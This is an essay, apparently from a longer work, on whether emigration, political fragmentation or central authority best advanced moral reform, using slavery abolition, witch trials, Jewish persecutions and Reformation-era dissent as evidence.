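Latin American villages provide better support for the case for staying. The political scientist Emily Sellars argued in 2019 that the chance to emigrate makes collective action harder. A book summary from the University of Oxford sets out the same argument. People who can leave put less effort into a risky campaign at home. Their neighbours see this, judge that the campaign will probably fail, and hold back too, even if they cannot leave. The authorities then have less reason to reform, which gives people another reason to go.

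The evidence covers Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s, where peasants were trying to get land from large estates. Peasant mobilisation and government land redistribution both rose when migration became harder and fell when it became easier. The ease of migration changed at different times in different places, for reasons unrelated to local land politics, so the land conflicts themselves are less likely to have caused the pattern.

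One likely reason emigration strengthened Swedish workers but weakened Mexican peasants is that their opponents wanted different things. Swedish landowners complained for decades that they were short of labour, and a public commission that reported in 1913 recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay. In Mexico and El Salvador, governments and landowners often put up with the loss of workers because it weakened the villages' campaigns for land, so peasants could not win concessions by threatening to leave.

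Most comparisons between countries link emigration to more democracy at home. Frédéric Docquier and his co-authors found in 2016 that, across a large sample of developing countries, higher emigration was followed by better scores on standard measures of democracy. Karadja and Prawitz list several other studies with similar results for emigration to more democratic countries, but also one in which Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri found that emigration during the Great Recession held back political change in Italy. Because measures of democracy track things like elections and civil liberties, a country can improve on all of them while its majority goes on doing something terrible to a minority. These studies are therefore weaker evidence about moral reform than about the freedom to campaign for it.

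### When leaving gives protest its force

The most direct reply to the case for staying is that people who cannot leave are often silent. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that exit can be an effective source of power that takes little effort to use, above all for people without a voice. Speaking up effectively takes time, education and organisation, which poor people tend to lack. If they can leave, officials have a reason to ask what they want before they go. Okin makes a similar argument about women in closed groups, though she was criticising people who thought the right to leave was enough. Warren would have governments pay for alternatives, for instance with school vouchers, so that people who are not rich can also threaten to leave.

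A ruler who is glad to see a penniless preacher go is not threatened by his departure, just as a school with a waiting list is not threatened when a student leaves with a voucher. Even dissenters whom a ruler needs have the most influence before they leave. Once they have gone, the ruler has already suffered the loss and has nothing more to gain from reform unless others may follow.

Complaints can have some effect of their own. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) counted how often users of Reddit discussion groups mentioned their moderators negatively. After accounting for departures, an otherwise typical group with 0.10 such complaints a day had a 22 percent chance of changing a rule or a moderator in the period, compared with 38 percent for a group with 1.23. A quarrel could have caused both the complaints and the changes, and moderators have much less to lose than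 governments. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaints matter only as a warning of departure.

People who have left can also keep taking part in reform at home, by sending money and ideas or, like many fugitives from slavery, by testifying about what they escaped. Fox's *Exit Followed by Voice* describes how rural Mexicans in the United States formed civic and political organisations and kept pressing for change in their home communities. They have also paid for public services that local governments could not or would not provide. Duquette-Rury's *Exit and Voice* found that this money often improved the services and made local government more responsive, but also shifted political power from residents to migrants who no longer lived there.

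## The case for central power: how large states spread reform and small ones shelter wrongs

The third view is that wrongs committed by the people who run or elect a local government usually end when a stronger authority overrules it. The victims often have no hope of winning reform from their own rulers, which is how reform happens in both the case for leaving and the case for staying. A border that protects a dissenter from a king's punishment also keeps reformers from helping victims on the other side.

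### Parliament and the colonies

Planters dominated the legislatures of Britain's Caribbean colonies. Parliament at first left the question of slavery to these legislatures, which balked at ending it, according to EBSCO's *1833, Act on the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*. After years of pressure from abolitionists and a revolt of 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831, Parliament overrode the colonial legislatures and passed an abolition law.

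The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) declares slavery "utterly and for ever abolished" throughout the British colonies from 1 August 1834. Colonial assemblies could still write detailed rules, but any provision that contradicted the act was void. The Crown could also pay up to 100 special magistrates to supervise the change, so it depended less on local magistrates.

Parliament gave the slaveholders generous terms. Only children under six became free at once. Everyone else had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, or 1840 if they worked in the fields, and an owner could sell the right to their labour. King's Collections, a site run by King's College London, explains that the planters received £20 million in compensation and that the apprentices worked without pay for three quarters of the week. Family Tree's *The Slavery Abolition Act 1833 receives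 Royal Assent* (2016) notes that the East India Company's territories, Ceylon and St Helena were exempt until 1843. Even so, the planters' assemblies seem very unlikely to have freed anyone by 1834 if Parliament had left them alone.

### The naval campaign

Parliament had no authority over Brazil, Spain or France. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain spent sixty years trying to make other countries give up theirs. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the effort cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The items they list add up to 1.95 percent.) For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national product in untied development aid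 between 1975 and 1996.

Naval, legal and diplomatic work accounted for very little of that money, only 0.05 percent of national income. The two largest items were the business Britain lost by leaving the slave trade, at 0.55 percent, and lower exports to its West Indian colonies, at 0.54 percent. Both figures depend on a guess about what Britain would have earned if it had carried on. But the losses were clearly large. British colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850.

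The patrols achieved fairly little. At their peak they occupied over 14 percent of the fleet, and they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). From 1811 to 1850, slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, based on Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 a decade. Slavers exploited political fragmentation, much as Spinoza's publisher had with his false title page, by sailing under another country's flag when one country agreed to stop the trade.

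The Atlantic slave trade ended when the importing countries began to enforce bans on their own coasts. Brazil's law of 1850 made the biggest difference, because by then nearly 80 percent of slave voyages were under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. Brazil acted under British coercion, which included a short war that year. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

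Coercion also strained Britain's relations with other powers. There was a war scare with the United States in 1841, and in 1845 French anger about British searches at sea forced Britain to suspend a search agreement. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the treaties against the slave trade as one of the first international regimes meant to enforce a humanitarian norm, by military means if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

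### Secession and the Thirteenth Amendment

In the United States, slaveholders tried to protect slavery by taking eleven states out of the union in 1860 and 1861. They had accepted central power when it suited them, relying on the federal Fugitive Slave Act to recover people who escaped to the North.

If the southern states that seceded had stayed in the Union, they could have blocked abolition for a very long time. Three quarters of the states must ratify a constitutional amendment. Early in 1861 that meant 26 of the 34, and only 19 were free states. Secession also emptied most of the southern seats in Congress, and in 1862 Congress ended slavery in the capital and the western territories. Hirschman worried that reformers who leave give up their influence at home, but in this case the defenders of slavery lost influence by leaving.

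The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Several defeated southern states ratified it while their new governments were under heavy federal pressure. Kentucky had stayed in the Union and still had slavery. Its legislature voted against the amendment, but the people enslaved there were freed when it took effect nationally.

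### Slaveholders who left

Individual slaveholders used exit as well. They could usually afford it better than their victims could, and they often took their victims with them.

In the 1820s, American settlers brought enslaved people to Texas, then part of Mexico. When Mexico abolished slavery nationally in 1829, the settlers resisted so strongly that the government soon exempted them, but they had good reason to fear that the exemption would not last. Texas broke away in 1836, partly over slavery and partly because the settlers objected to a new government in Mexico City that was taking power from the states. The constitution of independent Texas denied its congress any power to free slaves and forbade owners to free their own without permission unless they sent them out of the country. Texas had perhaps 5,000 enslaved people at the time and more than 180,000 by 1860.

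Abolition played a smaller part in the Great Trek, in which thousands of Dutch-speaking farmers, the Boers, left the British Cape Colony from about 1835 and founded republics inland. Piet Retief, one of their leaders, wrote a manifesto complaining of the losses they had suffered when Britain freed their slaves, but also of frontier raids and missionaries. Most of the trekkers came from eastern districts where slaveholding was less common. Retief promised that the new country would have no slavery, but trekkers captured African children and made them work as unpaid "apprentices" until they were adults, out of reach of British magistrates.

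After the American Civil War, several thousand white southerners moved to Brazil, where slavery was still legal and the emperor was offering cheap land. Historians disagree about how important slavery was in their decision. Many were escaping defeat and ruin, only some could afford to buy slaves, and many soon went home. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, so even those who had come for it could own slaves there for little more than twenty years.

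All three groups found a refuge, at least for a time. Nothing about what a refuge requires favours people with good causes.

### Witch trials and weak courts

Slavery offers only a few cases, each with many possible causes. Records of witch trials survive from hundreds of places, which allows statistical comparison. Most of the accused were victims rather than dissenters, since few held any unusual doctrine.

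A judge who followed the normal rules on torture and evidence could seldom convict anybody of witchcraft. Local judges often ignored the rules because frightened neighbours wanted a conviction. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, argue that central judges were stricter, partly because they had to consider where the panic would spread next. Suppose a trial is worth 12 units to a district, because it calms people down, and costs the district 10 in fees and disorder. It also spreads fear to the next district, where it does 5 units of harm. The local court holds the trial, because 12 is more than 10. A court responsible for both districts compares 12 with 15 and refuses. (The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning supports global rules on dangerous technology.)

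Johnson and Koyama compared 21 French regions over three periods between 1550 and 1700. They measured the crown's hold on each region by the revenue per head from its main direct tax. They controlled for lasting differences between regions, because some might always have been more prone to witch trials, and for changes common to all regions, because belief in witches might have faded everywhere at once. When taxes per head rose by one standard deviation, the number of trials fell by roughly half. Twelve regions held trials in the first period, seven in the second and three in the last.

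French court records also suggest that central authority restrained witch-hunts. The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, approved 74 of the 249 death sentences for witchcraft that reached it before 1600, and fewer than 5 percent of those that reached it between 1611 and 1640. In 1670 an apprentice weaver called Bacqué toured as many as 30 villages in the south-west with two counsellors from the regional court. The villagers filed past him one at a time, and he identified 6,210 of them as witches. The counsellors had begun proceedings when the finance minister, Colbert, annulled the prosecutions and had Bacqué sent to the Bastille.

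Colbert objected to the disorder and irregular procedure, and many educated people still believed in witches. The government protected the accused as a by-product of trying to collect taxes and keep order, so the protection did not depend on rulers having better moral views than their subjects.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the narrative evidence. The data cover only 63 combinations of region and period, five or six regions account for most of the trials, and the main estimates leave out regions that never had a trial. Some versions of the estimate are also statistically weak. As a region became more peaceful, its people might have paid more tax and panicked less without either change causing the other.

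### Competition that made things worse

Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, blame competition between churches for the trials. Where Catholics and Protestants competed for the same population, each side could win followers by showing that it was better at protecting them from the Devil. At Christmas 1628, Protestants at Wertheim in Germany asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg, both Catholic, were already doing so. They were comparing their ruler with his neighbours, as in yardstick competition, but to press him to execute more people.

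Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and of 424 battles in Europe's religious wars, which they used to measure how hard the churches were competing. They compared countries decade by decade from 1500 to 1699. Each additional battle was associated with about 8 percent more people tried, or about 3 percent more after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Battles in later decades did not predict trials in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that both followed a slow-moving trend. But war also causes hunger and disrupts courts, so a link between battles and trials doesn't prove that the churches used trials to advertise.

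Leeson and Russ also tested the weak-state explanation and found limited support for it. Countries with lower taxes per head tried more people, but the connection disappeared when they counted trials per million inhabitants. Their tax data covered six countries and did not include Germany or Switzerland, where 61 percent of the people in their records stood trial, so the test can hardly rule out weak government as a cause.

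Whichever explanation is right, Europe's divisions seem to have been bad for people suspected of witchcraft. Spain and Italy, where the Catholic church had no serious rival, executed few people for it, and a suspected witch was probably safer in Spain than in Germany. But the Spanish and Italian inquisitions hunted religious dissenters, including Protestants and converts who secretly kept their old faith, so a Lutheran was much safer in Saxony.

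### Attacks on Jews after cold seasons

Medieval rulers protected Jewish communities largely because they could tax them, and the protection depended on how much control the ruler had. In 1320, after several years of terrible harvests, a peasant movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked Jews across southern France. The king protected them when he could, but massacres took place where his authority was weak.

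Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, looked for this pattern across Europe between 1100 and 1800. They matched records of 821 expulsions and 545 violent attacks from 936 cities with Jewish populations to estimates of growing-season temperatures from tree rings and other sources. Cold seasons spoiled harvests, and persecution could not have caused the cold. When a five-year period was a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance of a persecution in the next five years rose from about 2 percent to between 3 and 3.5 percent. The effect of cold was about twice as large in places with weak states.

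Leaving out the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 roughly halves the effect. With yearly figures instead of five-year ones, the effect is no longer statistically clear once the estimate allows for events common to all of Europe. The measure of weakness is also crude, and it is poorly suited to a Germany of many small states. It scores the territory of each modern country by whether it had a government above the tribal level, whether that government was local or foreign, and how much of the territory it ruled.

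Anderson and colleagues found no sign that legal limits on rulers made Jews safer. A government strong enough to keep its promises when times were bad does seem to have helped. After about 1600, cold seasons no longer led to more persecution, a change they attribute partly to stronger states and partly to better grain markets. But most of the events in their data were expulsions, which an effective government can carry out more thoroughly than a weak one. They call state power "a two-edged sword" and give the Holocaust as the example.

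### Whatever the rulers believe

Defenders of fragmentation mainly reply that a central authority spreads whatever its holders believe, good or bad. The government of Louis XIV, which had stopped the prosecutions in the south-west in 1670, withdrew legal toleration from the Huguenots in 1685 and used soldiers to make them convert. The Jews whom Spain expelled survived as communities because other rulers, including the Ottoman sultan, let them in. If one ruler with Spain's policies had governed all of Europe, they would have had nowhere nearby to go.

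France's record on slavery is an even clearer example. The revolutionary government abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. His troops re-enslaved people in Guadeloupe but lost in Saint-Domingue, which declared independence as Haiti in 1804. The right to secede, too, can protect either slavery, as it did when Texas left Mexico, or freedom, as it did in Haiti.

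Defenders also point out that the powers that imposed abolition first had to be persuaded of it, and that this persuasion began in places free to differ. Pennsylvania Quakers turned against slavery early, Vermont banned it in 1777, and by 1804 every northern state had ended it or passed a law that would. A single federal rule for all thirteen states in the 1780s would almost certainly have allowed slavery.

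British abolitionism also developed far from the plantations. Kaufmann and Pape describe the core of the movement as middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the slave trade as one part of a general corruption in English life. They succeeded when the balance of power in Parliament forced a mainstream faction to bargain for their support. Campaigners in Manchester could organise without a planter as their magistrate or employer, which was hardly possible in Jamaica.

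A supporter of central power can accept all this and still point out that northern abolitionists persuaded many northerners but very few slaveholders, and that a free Vermont changed almost nothing for the people enslaved in Georgia.

### Where a reform begins and how it travels

We can test the two views against each other by checking whether reforms begin in one place and are then imposed by another. If fragmentation is enough, a reform should start somewhere that was free to differ from its neighbours and spread mainly because others copy it. If central power is what matters, the reform should stop at borders until somebody forces it across, and whether small places had tried it first should make little difference.

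Abolition seems to have needed both political fragmentation and central power. It began in separate jurisdictions and spread by example through the northern states and into Upper Canada, which passed a gradual emancipation law in 1793. Then it stalled at the edge of the plantation South for sixty years, until the Union army imposed it there. Kaufmann and Pape's figures similarly suggest that about a fifth of the slave trade ended because other countries chose to end it, and the rest because of British pressure.

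The decline of witch trials fits the case for central power better in France, where the restraint came from Paris. But the Dutch Republic, a loose union of largely self-governing provinces, stopped executing witches early in the seventeenth century, decades before France did, without anyone having to impose the change.

A small state can also reform first because it expects pressure from larger ones. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, fifteen years before Britain did. The minister behind the decision was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The Danish government expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller countries to do the same, and it wanted to act before they did.

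## Did Europe's borders protect heterodox thinkers?

In April 1521, Martin Luther refused before the emperor Charles V and the princes of Germany at Worms to take back what he had written against the church. Charles responded with the Edict of Worms, which made Luther an outlaw and banned his books. The edict did Luther little harm. Frederick, the ruler of Saxony, had his men stage a kidnapping on Luther's journey home and hid him in a castle, where he translated the New Testament into German. Luther returned to his university at Wittenberg the next year and remained an outlaw until he died of natural causes in 1546.

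Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who denied the Trinity, had lived for years under a false name in Vienne, a Catholic town in France. In 1553 the authorities there arrested him, partly on evidence from Protestant Geneva. He escaped from prison, and they burned an effigy of him. Four months after his escape, somebody recognised him in Geneva. The authorities in Vienne asked for his return, but the Genevan authorities refused. They consulted four other Protestant cities in Switzerland, which all condemned his views, and then burned him alive.

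Luther needed only one ruler willing to defy the emperor, and Frederick the Wise of Saxony protected him. Servetus fled Catholic France for Protestant Geneva, but both condemned him as a heretic. In 1553 hardly any government would have sheltered a man who denied the Trinity, though fifteen years later he might have been safe in Transylvania.

His death also produced a moral dissenter in the strict sense. Sebastian Castellio was a scholar who had left Geneva after quarrelling with its leading reformer, John Calvin. In 1554 he published a book arguing that Christians should not kill heretics. He was living in Basel, which was as Protestant as Geneva but outside Calvin's control. Even there he used a false name, and his next reply to Calvin stayed unpublished until 1612, long after his death.

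### Many rulers, many chances

Political division helped Luther more than Servetus because each ruler was more likely to protect Luther's doctrine. Suppose each ruler has a 20 percent chance of protecting a new doctrine. Under a single ruler, the doctrine will probably fail. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one protects it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. But if each ruler has only a 1 percent chance of protecting it, the chance with ten rulers is just under 10 percent.

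Grzymala-Busse (2024), in *How the Popes Helped Luther*, tested whether political fragmentation helped the Reformation across Europe. She divided the continent into a grid and compared the number of states in each cell with the number of cities that became Protestant. More fragmented areas were much more likely to adopt Protestantism. She argues that local rulers could protect reformers from both central authorities and nearby rivals, while in a centralised kingdom the king could more easily adopt the Reformation or defeat it. England and Spain fit this argument well. Henry VIII took the whole English church out of Rome's control, and the Spanish crown wiped out its few Protestant groups within a few years of discovering them.

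The Reformation might itself have split territories, which would make political division a result of Protestantism. If so, the number of states in a place fifty years later should also be correlated with Protestantism, but it was in only one version of this check. With every control included, the check has only 172 observations, so it is far from decisive.

German rulers' decisions depended partly on one another's, so the arithmetic's assumption of independence does not hold. Cantoni (2010), in *Adopting a New Religion*, found that territories close to Wittenberg were more likely to become Protestant. He argues that this was because breaking with Rome was legally risky for a prince and more likely to succeed once powerful neighbours had done it. A small state surrounded by hostile ones may therefore be a poor refuge, even if its ruler sympathises with dissenters.

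Earlier popes helped create the political division that saved Luther. In *Tilly Goes to Church* (2022), Grzymala-Busse argues that the medieval papacy saw the German emperors as its most dangerous rivals and deliberately weakened them. While the emperors were away fighting, princes and cities took over authority at home. The popes left the kings of England and France alone or even helped them, so those kingdoms centralised much earlier. By 1521, the emperor could outlaw Luther but had no practical way to arrest him in Saxony.

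This division mainly protected the prince's choice of religion. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 confirmed that choice for Catholic and Lutheran princes but gave their subjects much less. The quarrel between the two churches had already done little to help Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and often refused to bear arms. In 1529, both Catholic and Lutheran princes approved the death penalty for adult rebaptism.

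### Which writers fled

Potrafke and Vaubel asked 40 experts to name people who had published in favour of a liberal order in twenty European countries between 1660 and 1961. Of the 401 authors, 197 fled repression at least once, 41 emigrated only for other reasons, and 163 never left.

The study treated every year of an author's adult life as a separate opportunity to leave. It compared years in which one of four repressive events occurred with other years, adjusting for the author's age and occupation and for the size and income of the countries involved. The table shows by how many percentage points each event raised the chance of emigrating that year. The last column also adjusts for differences between decades.

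| Event | Main estimate | Allowing for decade |
|---|---|---|
| Return of an authoritarian monarchy | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Suppression of liberal protests | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Totalitarian takeover | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Occupation by a repressive foreign power | 7.7 | 5.7 |

These effects are large. The authors who emigrated at some point made about 260 moves in 10,417 years of adult life, an average chance of 2.5 percent a year. Against that baseline, a totalitarian takeover raised the chance of moving several times over. The largest response came immediately, but more departures followed over the next five years.

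Authors were also more likely to leave poor countries and to go to rich ones. A university education made no clear difference. About 90 percent of the political writers and 86 percent of the journalists emigrated, against 43 percent of the economists, who Potrafke and Vaubel suspect were less outspoken. Potrafke and Vaubel contradict themselves on age, describing the middle-aged as more likely to leave in their abstract and less likely in their conclusion. Their estimates fit the abstract, since the estimated likelihood of leaving rises with age and then falls.

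Most of the experts who chose the names belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of classical liberals, or were recommended by its members. At least two of them, Ljubo Sirc and Svetozar Pejovich, are also among the emigrants in the data. Experts on the left would surely have chosen different names, with Karl Marx near the top. This bias matters less than it might, because Marx also fled to London, and socialists probably responded to repression in much the same way. A bigger problem is that the data leave out people who wanted to leave and couldn't. Sirc was in a Yugoslav prison from 1947 to 1954 and left only the year after his release.

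The study shows that repression made writers flee, but not that the risk of losing them made rulers less repressive, which is the more ambitious half of the case for divided power. If anything, each flight is a case in which that risk failed to restrain the ruler. Where it did restrain the ruler, the writer had no reason to leave, so the data don't record these cases. Potrafke and Vaubel also suspect that rulers suffered more from losing merchants and inventors than from losing "somewhat unruly social thinkers".

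Fifty of the authors who left within five years of a repressive event went to the United States, more than to any other country, followed by 42 to Britain, 37 to France and 33 to Switzerland. Europe's borders helped many of these people, but refuge across an ocean was safest when an enemy could overrun most of the continent.

### An index of fragmentation

Finding out whether political division protected thinkers who stayed where they were requires comparing places. In *Divided into progress!*, Cabello (2026) compared European cities between 1100 and 1900. For each city and decade, he measured the number of famous intellectuals and artists per head and how politically divided the surrounding region was, at distances from 100 to 500 kilometres.

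His index of fragmentation is one minus the sum of the squared shares that the different states hold in the region:

F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four states each hold a quarter of the region, the squared shares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the index is 0.75. If one state holds 90 percent and another holds 10 percent, the squared shares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the index is 0.18. A region under one ruler scores zero. The index is the chance that two randomly chosen points in the region have different rulers, which is closer to what matters to a fugitive than the number of states. A region made up of a big kingdom and twenty tiny principalities along its coast has 21 states, but most of its people still live far from a border.

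This index doesn't measure whether the states differ in religion, so Cabello built a second one from the recorded faiths of famous people. It combines three levels of detail, and the broadest level, which separates Catholics, other Christians, Jews and Muslims, has half the weight. A city that was half Catholic and half Lutheran would score 0.5. One that was half Lutheran and half Calvinist would score 0.25, because both groups count as "other Christians" at the broadest level.

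Cabello found that cities in politically divided regions later had more religious diversity and more universities. They also gained more famous thinkers and artists in times of religious peace and lost fewer in times of conflict. The comparison controls for how well each city was already doing, and for its population, language and country.

The growth in universities came partly from rivalry. Rulers wanted officials trained at home, and during the schism of 1378 to 1417 competing popes founded universities to win allies. Within a single state, an established university could often block new ones, as Pavia did in the duchy of Milan. Fragmentation also provided refuge. Cabello traced where Jews born in Portugal, Italy and Germany between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries ended up. Many of those born in Italy stayed among the Italian states, and the pattern for those born in Germany was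 similar. A Jew driven out of one Italian city could often settle in another where people spoke the same language.

### The Habsburg accident

Divided regions might differ from united ones in many ways that no index captures. Cabello therefore looked for a change in fragmentation unrelated to how creative the cities were, and found one in the inheritance of Charles V. An unplanned series of marriages and early deaths left Charles the Low Countries, Spain with southern Italy, and the Austrian lands. Much of Europe suddenly became less divided, and a slowdown in creativity followed.

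Luther began his protest in 1517, just as Charles was collecting his inheritance, and Cabello himself attributes the slowdown to religious conflict. We therefore can't use this accident of inheritance to isolate the effect of concentrated power, because Charles gained enormous power and faced a heresy he wanted to suppress at almost the same time.

*The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (Cabello 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, from the Low Countries. The revolt against Spain in 1566 began in the south, where Antwerp produced more scientists than any other city in the region. But Spanish troops marching up from Italy reached the south first, while natural barriers protected the north. The front line became a border between a Catholic south and a Protestant north that had previously shared a language and much of their culture. During the seventeenth century Antwerp became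 a minor source of scientists. Among 75 cities near the line, those under Spain had roughly 40 percent fewer notable scientists per head than otherwise expected.

Cabello found that the emigration of scientists explains very little of the Catholic decline, although many educated people did leave Antwerp. Cities that lost more scientists to migration did not do clearly worse, and growth slowed in Europe as a whole, which would not have happened if talent had merely moved north. Joel Mokyr's wandering philosophers existed, but they were unusual. The median scientist of the sixteenth century died about ten kilometres from where he was born.

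Borders seem to have helped mainly by limiting how far the authorities could enforce their rules. Science declined most where enforcement was easiest, such as the Spanish Empire and cities with a tribunal of the Inquisition. Most German states never properly enforced the Edict of Worms, but Bavaria and Cologne did, and cities that remained Catholic fell behind soon afterwards. Spain also restricted exit. After discovering secret Protestant groups in 1557 and 1558, it introduced the death penalty for owning forbidden books and banned its subjects from studying abroad. About half of Spanish researchers had visited a foreign university before the ban, and almost none did afterwards.

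Complete Protestant control also harmed science. Cities that were more than 80 percent Calvinist had about a quarter less growth in scientists per head, while Protestant cities with a sizeable Catholic minority had about a fifth more. Cabello thinks minorities made orthodoxy harder to impose. He doubts that the mixture of ideas was the reason, since Poland and Hungary were also religiously diverse but had no comparable rise in science. In his view, Protestants were no more tolerant than Catholics, only worse organised, and a united Protestant church backed by a great power might have stopped modern science. This is speculation, but Geneva's execution of Servetus for heresy makes it plausible.

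Many historians of science dismiss the idea that the Catholic reaction held science back as a remnant of Protestant propaganda. They have good reasons to be suspicious, since the Inquisition killed far fewer people than its reputation suggests and the Jesuits taught a great deal of science. France also counts against the view that borders were essential. It was a large Catholic kingdom, and its intellectual life recovered strongly after the king granted Protestants toleration in 1598. A single tolerant ruler could protect dissenters as well as a divided continent whose rulers failed to suppress them, at least until a successor changed the policy, as Louis XIV did in 1685.

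When the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, Descartes was beyond its reach in the Dutch Republic, but he was still frightened enough that he nearly burned his papers. According to a column on VoxEU, a publisher in Protestant Strasbourg reissued Galileo's condemned *Dialogo* in 1635, while Galileo was under house arrest near Florence.

### What famous scientists tell us about dissent

None of these studies counts moral dissenters. Cabello counts people who became famous enough for an online biography, and a brilliant astronomer or painter can accept every moral practice of the day. The seventeenth-century Dutch Republic had more than its share of great scientists, and its printers could publish Galileo, but that freedom did not help the enslaved Africans whom Dutch ships were carrying across the Atlantic.

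A count of famous people also records where they lived and worked, not how the authorities treated them. One of Cabello's measures assigns scientists to the cities where they were born and died. Servetus, the first European to correctly describe how blood passes through the lungs, was executed in Geneva, so this measure would count him among the city's scientists.

The counts are more useful as indirect evidence of how well persecution worked. Censors in sixteenth-century Spain were after heretics, but science suffered too because the same bans on books and travel affected everyone who read. Most of the scientific books that inspectors confiscated there were not on the list of forbidden works. If controls aimed at religion could do this much harm to astronomers, they were probably at least as hard on the dissenters they were meant for. But a government that leaves astronomers alone, because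 they threaten nobody's income, may still punish a preacher who tells landowners to free their serfs.

### Free cities and closed borders

The economists Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini put more weight on how a city governed itself than on how many states surrounded it. They studied almost 22,000 notable people in the arts, scholarship and business born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. When a city won the right to govern itself as a commune, births of such people there rose by about 25 percent of the average within the same century, and more of them moved there. Population and wages did not predict where creative people would appear.

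Communes protected trade and personal freedoms, including freedom of movement and freedom from censorship, and they attracted exiles. These protections may have helped dissenters more than a nearby border did. But the effects of self-government and political fragmentation are hard to separate, because cities won self-government more easily where no strong ruler controlled the region. Grzymala-Busse argues that the papal campaigns against the German emperors produced both a divided empire and free cities inside it. Cabello's results on Catholic enforcement hardly change when he controls for self-government, which suggests that good local institutions were only part of the explanation.

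Borders also kept people out. *Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital* (2026), a working paper, presents evidence that Europe's many borders obstructed the migration of its most talented people, and that this helped determine which regions became rich. Fragmentation could therefore put a refuge nearby while making it harder to move there. Someone crossing from Saxony to a neighbouring state in 1600 might have faced a different church and a guild that refused to admit him. In a single large country he could have travelled much further without crossing a border, but he would still have lived under the ruler he was fleeing.

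### The comparison with China

Since Hume, much of the argument has relied on the contrast between divided Europe and united China. Dincecco and Wang provide evidence for this contrast, though it concerns taxpayers rather than dissenters. They recorded more than 850 major land conflicts in Europe between 1000 and 1799 and about 1,470 in China, so Europe was not unusual in being violent. Most of the European conflicts were between states, while more than 65 percent of the Chinese ones were rebellions and civil wars. Chinese elites also held much of their wealth in land, which they could not take abroad, and this weakened their bargaining position with the emperor.

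The Chinese emperor may not have found it easy to control what people thought. In the 1780s, the Chinese state collected revenue worth less than half a gram of gold per head, compared with about 11 grams in England. With so little revenue, it had few officials per subject, so a dissenter in a distant province might go unnoticed for years.

Li Zhi, a retired official who mocked the Confucian orthodoxy of the Ming dynasty and argued that women were as capable of learning as men, published freely for more than a decade under the protection of friends. In 1600 his enemies in the town of Macheng had his home burned down, and he moved north to stay with another friend near Beijing. Two years later the emperor ordered his arrest, and he killed himself in prison. He could move away from local enemies, much as Castellio had, but no move within China could take him beyond the emperor's authority. His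 books survived a ban because readers kept copying and printing them.

Comparing China before and after its unification is more informative than comparing two civilisations that differed in religion, language, family life and much else. Before the Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BCE, rival states fought over it for more than two centuries, and teachers with incompatible doctrines travelled from court to court looking for a ruler who would listen. Among them were the Mohists, followers of Mozi, who condemned wars of conquest as robbery on a larger scale. Eight years after unification, the first emperor ordered the burning of most privately held works of philosophy and history, and the Mohists faded out within a few generations. However, the division that had let them move between courts had also helped produce the wars they opposed.

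## Religious emigrants and the societies they built

Whole congregations crossed borders too, and some of them made the laws where they settled. Fleeing persecution shows that a group objects to being persecuted, but it doesn't show whether the group objects to persecuting others or to any other wrong. That becomes clear only once the group has power over other people.

### The right to leave

In the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German states, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 allowed subjects who disagreed with their prince's choice of church to sell their property and move away with their families. They first had to pay any taxes they owed and "a reasonable sum" to buy themselves out of obligations to their lord (*The Religious Peace of Augsburg*, German History in Documents and Images). Serfs gained very little, because they still needed their lord's permission to leave (*Ius emigrandi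 of the Religious Peace of Augsburg*, German History Intersections).

The Peace of Augsburg left out everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran, including Calvinists and Anabaptists. It also barred a prince from protecting another prince's dissenting subjects. A Lutheran living under a Catholic bishop could move to the Lutheran duchy next door but could not ask its duke for help at home. The princes had agreed to stop interfering in one another's territories, and emigration let them send away dissenters who would otherwise have been trapped.

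The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, made it easier for religious minorities to stay. The treaty text in German History in Documents and Images sets 1624 as a benchmark year. Lutheran subjects of Catholic lords could continue to practise their religion if they had done so at any time that year. People without that protection could worship at home, attend church in a neighbouring territory and send their children to school there. They could not be barred from guilds, hospitals or churchyards. Those who emigrated could leave their property in the care of relatives and return to visit it without a passport.

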